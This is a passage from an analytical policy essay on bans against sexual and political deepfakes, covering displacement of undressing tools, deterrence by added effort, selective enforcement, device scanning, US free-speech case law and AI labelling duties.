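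That is clear evidence of displacement. But 5,000 is about a seventh of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. A file on a general research site is also harder to find by chance than one in a gallery with sample pictures. Users may have saved other models in places that journalists didn't find, but the public supply probably shrank and became less convenient.

Hugging Face remained an easy place to find other tools. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain request. In a larger group of tools, only 3% had any moderation. The audit came out in July 2026, four months before companies had to comply with the EU ban. Repeating the test in 2027 would give one of the first direct measurements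 of the ban's effect.

Shultz and colleagues published another baseline in October 2026. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Forty-six of them were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images online | 8 |
| A page about the person with links to AI generation tools | 22 |
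| A page, source material or a request naming the person | 11 |
| A search record whose content was gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search record for a site since removed, for example after a seizure | 26 |

One person can appear in several rows. Far fewer than 50 people had manipulated images online, so most of the 50 were exposed to something less direct. The 22 in the second row are the most relevant to the supply of tools. They appear on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app. A gateway site may contain no deepfake, so a duty to remove images would not cover it. Search engines also kept listing sites that the authorities had taken down.

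The researchers want the EU ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment providers, hosting firms and domain registrars to be required to check their customers. This requirement would fall on suppliers that even an anonymous site needs. It might also lead banks and hosts to drop lawful adult businesses as a precaution, much as uncertain export rules once led software firms to remove more encryption than they had to.

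### Where the users go

When a tool disappears, its users can stop, switch to another company's tool or start generating images locally. After MrDeepFakes closed, output on three rival sites didn't fall below its expected level, but counts of published material don't capture any shift to private, local generation.

The most worrying kind of displacement would be users switching to models they run locally, because this removes the logs and filters of a hosted service. It is also the hardest kind to measure, because downloads of image models could rise after a ban simply because the models improved, and most people who download them want them for purposes the ban does not cover.

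Counting users can also overstate a ban's effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people use an undressing app, of whom 900 make two images a month each and 100 make fifty. A ban closes the app. Of the light users, 700 stop and 200 find another site, while all the heavy users move to local models. The number of users falls by 70%, but monthly images fall only from 6,800 to 5,400, or about 21%, and the heaviest users can no longer be observed. The ban would still have done some good, since most of the 700 who stopped had probably been making pictures of people they knew.

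Suppliers vary as much as users do. Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai's models of real people all came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half the accounts had shared only one model each, so the other half had supplied 96% of the total. A host could sharply reduce new uploads by banning the busiest accounts. Uploaders are also better targets for the law than the people who use their models, because uploaders have to publish something.

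### How much effort puts people off

Making a replacement model takes a little work. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues found, 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes of training are enough on a computer with 24 gigabytes of video memory. That is an expensive gaming machine, which many adults and most schoolchildren don't own. The public libraries matter because they let people without one use models that others have trained.

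Extra effort has an advantage over punishment as a deterrent because it affects everyone who wants the image. Suppose that people value their time at £6 an hour. If app stores and search engines make an undressing tool take ten minutes longer to find, each user loses time worth £1. This is ten times Daniel's original expected penalty of 10 pence, and twice the 50 pence that the mildly curious person would pay for the image. It would take more than eight hours of extra effort to outweigh the £50 that the image is worth to Daniel.

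With local generation, most of the effort also comes at the start. If setting up a model takes three hours of a person's time, worth £18, that works out at £18 for a single image but 18 pence each for 100. Such a barrier deters people who want one picture on a whim more than those who plan to make many.

Small obstacles seem to matter elsewhere online, such as the extra warning screen in the Australian sharing experiment and the blocking of dozens of pirate sites at once in Britain. Both examples fit the idea that casual users give up quickly, but neither shows how large the effect would be for deepfakes.

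Tushnet expected the same of Grok. If it behaved like the other major models, she said, people could still make these images, but less easily. To find out how much the added difficulty matters, researchers could survey teenagers anonymously before and after a major app store removes its undressing apps, and ask those who had used one what they did next. The answers would be most useful if researchers separated teenagers who had tried an app once from those who used one every week.

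## Arguments for and against passing a ban that can rarely be enforced

Lawmakers have to vote on a ban before anyone knows how many people it will restrain. A ban on making sexual deepfakes at home will probably deter few determined users, so its supporters need reasons that hold even if those users make the images anyway. Opponents have to show that the ban does some harm, because a law with no effect would waste little more than the time spent passing it.

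### Recognising a wrong to the victim

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, was among the most prominent campaigners for the English creation offence. In *The 'New Voyeurism'* (2025), McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak compare making a sexual deepfake with spying on someone. In outline, the argument for recognition is:

1. Making a sexual image of a woman without her consent wrongs her, even if nobody else sees it.
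2. The criminal law should cover serious sexual wrongs, as it already covers voyeurism.
3. By leaving the act legal, the state treats the wrong as trivial.
4. Parliament should therefore make it a crime, whether or not that prevents any images.

The comparison mainly supports the first step. In England, a man commits an offence if, for his own gratification, he secretly watches his neighbour undress, even if she never finds out.

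The argument also affects how to write the law. If the wrong lies in the lack of consent, the maker's motive shouldn't matter. Ministers at first wanted prosecutors to prove that the maker sought sexual gratification or meant to cause distress. Campaigners and Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, objected, and the offence that Parliament passed doesn't require proof of either motive.

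A critic can reply that Daniel might also imagine his colleague naked, and hardly anyone would make that a crime. She would know no more about the fantasy than about the picture. But a picture is a file that other people can find and copy, so making it exposes her to a risk she never accepted. That answer is weaker if he deletes the file within the hour. A supporter must then say that a realistic image is wrong in itself, because it gives him a view of her body that she has refused him. People who reject that claim will probably reject this argument for the ban too.

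Recognition may also mean little to a victim if nothing follows from it. Police in England and Wales have charged someone in only about one in twenty recorded cases of intimate image abuse. A woman who is told that she is the victim of a crime but that nobody will investigate it may not feel that the state is on her side.

### Acting when an image comes to light

Supporters also argue that some private images eventually come to light, and police can charge the person who made them only if making them was a crime. If Daniel's partner finds the picture two years later, a court can confiscate both the picture and the laptop, which may matter more to the colleague than a fine.

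Existing powers already apply to much of this conduct. Without a new law, a school can discipline a pupil for keeping fake nudes of classmates, and men who share such images usually face heavier charges for sharing them. The offence adds most when someone finds images that the maker never shared, or when police can't prove that he did. A law against sharing would not have protected most of the people in the Seoul police officer's collection.

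A drawback of such a ban is that some of the people caught will be children. A head teacher may hesitate to report a 14-year-old for a sexual offence, and a law that gives police the power to act doesn't set out when a warning would be better.

### Setting the norm before the practice spreads

Supporters can also argue that a law passed while deepfakes are rare should achieve more than the same law passed later. Bénabou and Tirole's model implies that rare acts carry more stigma, and Acemoglu and Jackson's implies that witnesses with nothing to hide are more willing to report them.

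However, an early law can't create agreement where there is none. Texas and California passed the first state laws against political deepfakes in 2019, according to *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau's survey of such laws. In 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, circulated pictures of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci that appeared to be AI-generated. DeSantis's staff said that Trump's campaign was posting fakes too and that they were responding in kind. Two state laws could hardly have settled a national norm, but this excuse shows how quickly a descriptive norm ("the other side does it") can form among people who know the practice is controversial.

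### Selective enforcement

If many people break a law and police can pursue only a few, officials have to choose which ones. The legal scholar William Stuntz argued in *Self-Defeating Crimes* (2000) that this discretion can defeat a law's moral purpose. Officials tend to pursue the people who are easiest to catch or whom they already watch. Those people see others break the same law without consequence and conclude that it is a pretext, which weakens the norm that lawmakers wanted to strengthen.

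Device searches show how this could happen without any deliberate bias. Suppose that two groups each contain 5,000 people who have made a sexual deepfake. For unrelated reasons, police seize devices from 2% of one group and 0.2% of the other. They find 100 offenders in the heavily policed group and ten in the other, so 91% of the defendants come from one group although both offended equally. (These numbers are invented.)

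Deepfake laws are less exposed to selective enforcement than drug laws, because most known cases start with a complaint rather than a police search. But relying on complaints also skews enforcement, since victims are more likely to report if they expect the police to believe them, and careless offenders are more likely to be caught than careful ones.

A law can also do harm when officials don't enforce it. In *Beyond the Enforcement Principle* (2001), the legal scholar Ryan Goodman used interviews with gay and lesbian South Africans to study the effects of rarely enforced sodomy laws. He found that these laws damaged people's view of themselves and encouraged relatives, strangers and police officers to treat them as criminals. American courts also used such laws outside criminal cases. In 1995 Virginia's highest court cited the state's sodomy law when it denied Sharon Bottoms custody of her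 son, though nobody had prosecuted her.

Goodman's findings are some of the best evidence that an unenforced law can change how people think and behave, which the case for a creation offence depends on. They also help opponents, because they show that the change can be cruel. However, the sodomy laws stigmatised people for consensual acts and for who they were, whereas a creation offence stigmatises something done to a person who didn't agree to it. The findings are therefore a stronger argument against banning private acts that have no victim than against a creation offence.

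### Symbolic bans in place of better measures

Another objection is that a ban can take the place of more useful measures. Politicians have limited time and money, and a new offence lets them show concern while using little of either. Once they have passed it, the public may stop demanding police training, support for victims or action against the companies that supply the tools. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a related point about rules for AI developers and platforms in *The Deepfake Challenge*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He warns that technically impossible mandates create "the illusion of safety".

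How much this matters depends on how far the ban reduces the chance of the better measure being adopted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a creation offence would prevent 200 images a year and a well-funded programme would prevent 1,500. If passing the offence cuts the programme's chance of approval by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 150 fewer images prevented a year, which is less than the 200 the offence prevents, so the offence is still worth having. If the cut is more than about 13 points (200/1,500), the offence does more harm than good.

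Nobody has measured whether passing a ban takes the place of other action, and it could instead encourage more. In Britain the creation offence came in the same year as an online reporting service and a ban on the tools, so it doesn't seem to have ended the government's interest in the problem. A scandal can lead to several laws at once. Substitution is more likely later, when police chiefs ask for money to enforce an offence that ministers have already called a success.

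### Pressure to search private devices

A ban on private conduct may also lead to demands for surveillance. Poor compliance makes ministers look ineffective, and the only way to detect local generation as it happens is to monitor people's devices. Privacy groups have argued similarly about child sexual abuse material. In 2021 Apple announced that it would check iPhone photos for known abuse images before they reached its cloud storage, but it dropped the plan after privacy groups and security researchers objected. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect such material.

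Scanning for sexual deepfakes of adults would be much less accurate. Apple's system would have compared photos with a list of known images, but a picture Daniel has just generated wouldn't be on one. Software would have to classify each picture by its content. Suppose it checks 10 billion pictures, of which 100,000 are illegal deepfakes. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, it raises 90,000 correct alarms and about 10 million false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. The software also can't determine whether the person in a picture consented. And Daniel could run his model on a computer without the scanner.

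Lawmakers don't have to give in to this pressure. They can leave the offence poorly enforced, or limit monitoring to people who have already given police a reason for it, as with the man in Harlow whose monitored device alerted officers. The objection is most serious for the content that people condemn most strongly, because voters who agree on banning it are also most willing to accept searches of everyone, which could make scanning easier to pass too.

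### Burdens on lawful speech and research

Broad bans can deter people who have done nothing wrong. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, a guide from the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), cites Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. Under that law, someone could go to jail for sharing a fake even if nobody believed it and it harmed no one. FIRE fears that people unsure of the limits will also avoid lawful satire. AlgorithmWatch has a similar worry about open-source developers.

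Most of these objections are to a ban's breadth, so a narrow offence avoids them. The English law covers realistic intimate images made without consent, a category that contains little satire or research. Ball accepts that kind of narrow target. He prefers laws that make users liable for disseminating certain content, including non-consensual sexual images and deepfakes of candidates, instead of requiring companies to prevent it. Under such laws, Daniel would be liable only after he had shared the picture.

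An unenforceable rule also burdens people unequally. People who want to obey it have to work out what it allows and give up anything doubtful, while people who don't care lose nothing. When a ban affects more lawful activity, more of the burden falls on people it was never meant to restrain.

### The American limit on punishing private possession

The US Constitution limits what lawmakers can punish inside the home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films that police had found in his house. The Court held that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own ..." what to read or watch. The government could still punish people for selling obscene material or carrying it across state lines.

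The Court made an exception in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) for sexual images of real children. It reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the victims, not to control the owner's mind. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that applied even if the images involved no real child and weren't obscene. It did not decide in that case whether someone could keep obscene images of children who don't exist.

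In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), decided on 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not prosecute Anderegg for possessing sexual images of children at home. The government accepts that the images in the charges show no real child. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and generated hundreds of such images. Investigators traced him after Meta reported that someone had sent such pictures to a minor on Instagram.

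Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reproduces the full opinion, sets out the government's four main arguments for the ban: offenders could use the images to groom children, the images might normalise abuse, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and realistic fakes make it hard to prove that a child in an image is real. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. Prosecutors also pointed out that Anderegg had downloaded the model from the internet, but this made no difference because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

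The ruling covers only possession at home. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor, and the appeal didn't decide whether the Constitution protects making them in private. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance, as does Calvert (2026) in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. The judges also quoted Justice Clarence Thomas, who warned in 2002 that if technology made it impossible to prove that children in images were real, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images as well. By that reasoning, the difficulty of enforcing one law could be grounds for passing a broader one.

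Daniel's picture would raise a different question because it shows a real woman. In 2002 the Court observed that altered photographs of real children affect those children's interests, and it left the ban on such photographs in place. A state could argue that a sexual deepfake also has a real victim. A defendant could answer that the exception in *Osborne* also depended on the images recording actual abuse, which a deepfake doesn't do. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current doctrine largely protects even non-consensual sexual AI images, and considers this a failure of the doctrine. Courts could eventually decide the question in a case under Florida's law against generating such images. The English offence faces no comparable obstacle, since British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament.

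### Political deepfakes in court

Stewart and Littau cite a count of at least 20 American states that had passed laws against deceptive AI content in elections by July 2025. Most of these laws cover sharing such content. A Georgia bill would also have made it a felony to create it with intent to manipulate an election, punishable by at least two years in prison. Opponents called the bill an attack on memes. One of its sponsors replied with an AI-made recording in which two of the opponents seemed to support it. The bill died in the state senate in 2024.

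Several of the laws that did pass have failed in court. California let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election deepfake sue over it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement in the voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but found the law vague and far too broad. It punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It also allowed parody only with a label, which would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Government, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025).

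A court blocked a Hawaii law in January 2026, partly because it feared "discretionary and targeted enforcement that discriminates based on viewpoint", according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state’s satire censorship law* (2026), a statement from the winning lawyers. In September a judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law on AI campaign advertisements, but only against a former legislator and a political committee, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

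Minnesota has had more success with a law against AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to one, and a federal judge has twice refused to suspend it while xAI's lawsuit continues (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, and he also weighed xAI's delay in suing against the company. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, 2026), so the law could still be struck down.

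Agreement about the norm explains only part of this difference. Georgia's lower house passed its deepfake bill with overwhelming support from both parties. Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in force for now because a challenger waited 16 months to ask for its suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). What else the law restricts matters more. A ban on deceptive political content also restricts jokes and criticism that many people value, and the officials who enforce it may be the targets of the jokes. A ban on fake nude images of people made without their consent restricts much less that anyone would defend.

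### Three hard cases

Daniel's deepfake of his colleague, which he never shares, is the strongest case for a rarely enforced ban. The victim is identifiable, most people think such images are harmful, and the ban restricts little lawful expression. If the image surfaces, police can use the law. The expected benefit is still modest, since Daniel may never learn of the ban or may ignore it. Parliament could reasonably pass it anyway, provided it also funds investigations and rules out scanning everyone's devices. Someone who believes that a private image is no worse than a fantasy would still think that making one doesn't justify a criminal record.

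Suppose instead that Daniel's neighbour Priya generates a video of the prime minister confessing to having broken every election promise, and watches it alone. Nearly every argument for the ban fails here. Politicians have to put up with ridicule, people disagree about whether such parody is wrong, and the video misleads nobody while it stays on her computer. The danger of selective enforcement is also greatest here, because a government could use the offence to search its critics' laptops. Even Georgia's bill would have required an intent to manipulate an election. If Priya later posts the video as a genuine recording, a law on election fraud or defamation can cover the deception. A sexual image of the prime minister would be closer to Daniel's case, because calling it satire doesn't make it consensual.

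The last picture is of a mountain lake that doesn't exist. Its maker hangs it in the hall without a label saying that an AI model made it. A duty to label it would protect nobody, because the picture has no victim. There is more reason to require a label if the maker posts the picture online, where unlabelled fakes may gradually make people less willing to trust photographs. But users can remove a label in seconds, so only honest people would label their pictures. Viewers might then take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

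FIRE objects to labelling even harmless AI footage, such as a cornfield in a campaign advertisement, because the label may make viewers distrust an advertisement that doesn't deceive them. Stewart and Littau prefer watermarks added by AI companies and labels added by online services, which would at least place the duty on firms that regulators can find. If the maker uses the lake to advertise a holiday cottage, consumer law already prohibits the deception. A general labelling duty for private users would mostly create millions of trivial offences, and could weaken respect for the rule against sexual deepfakes.
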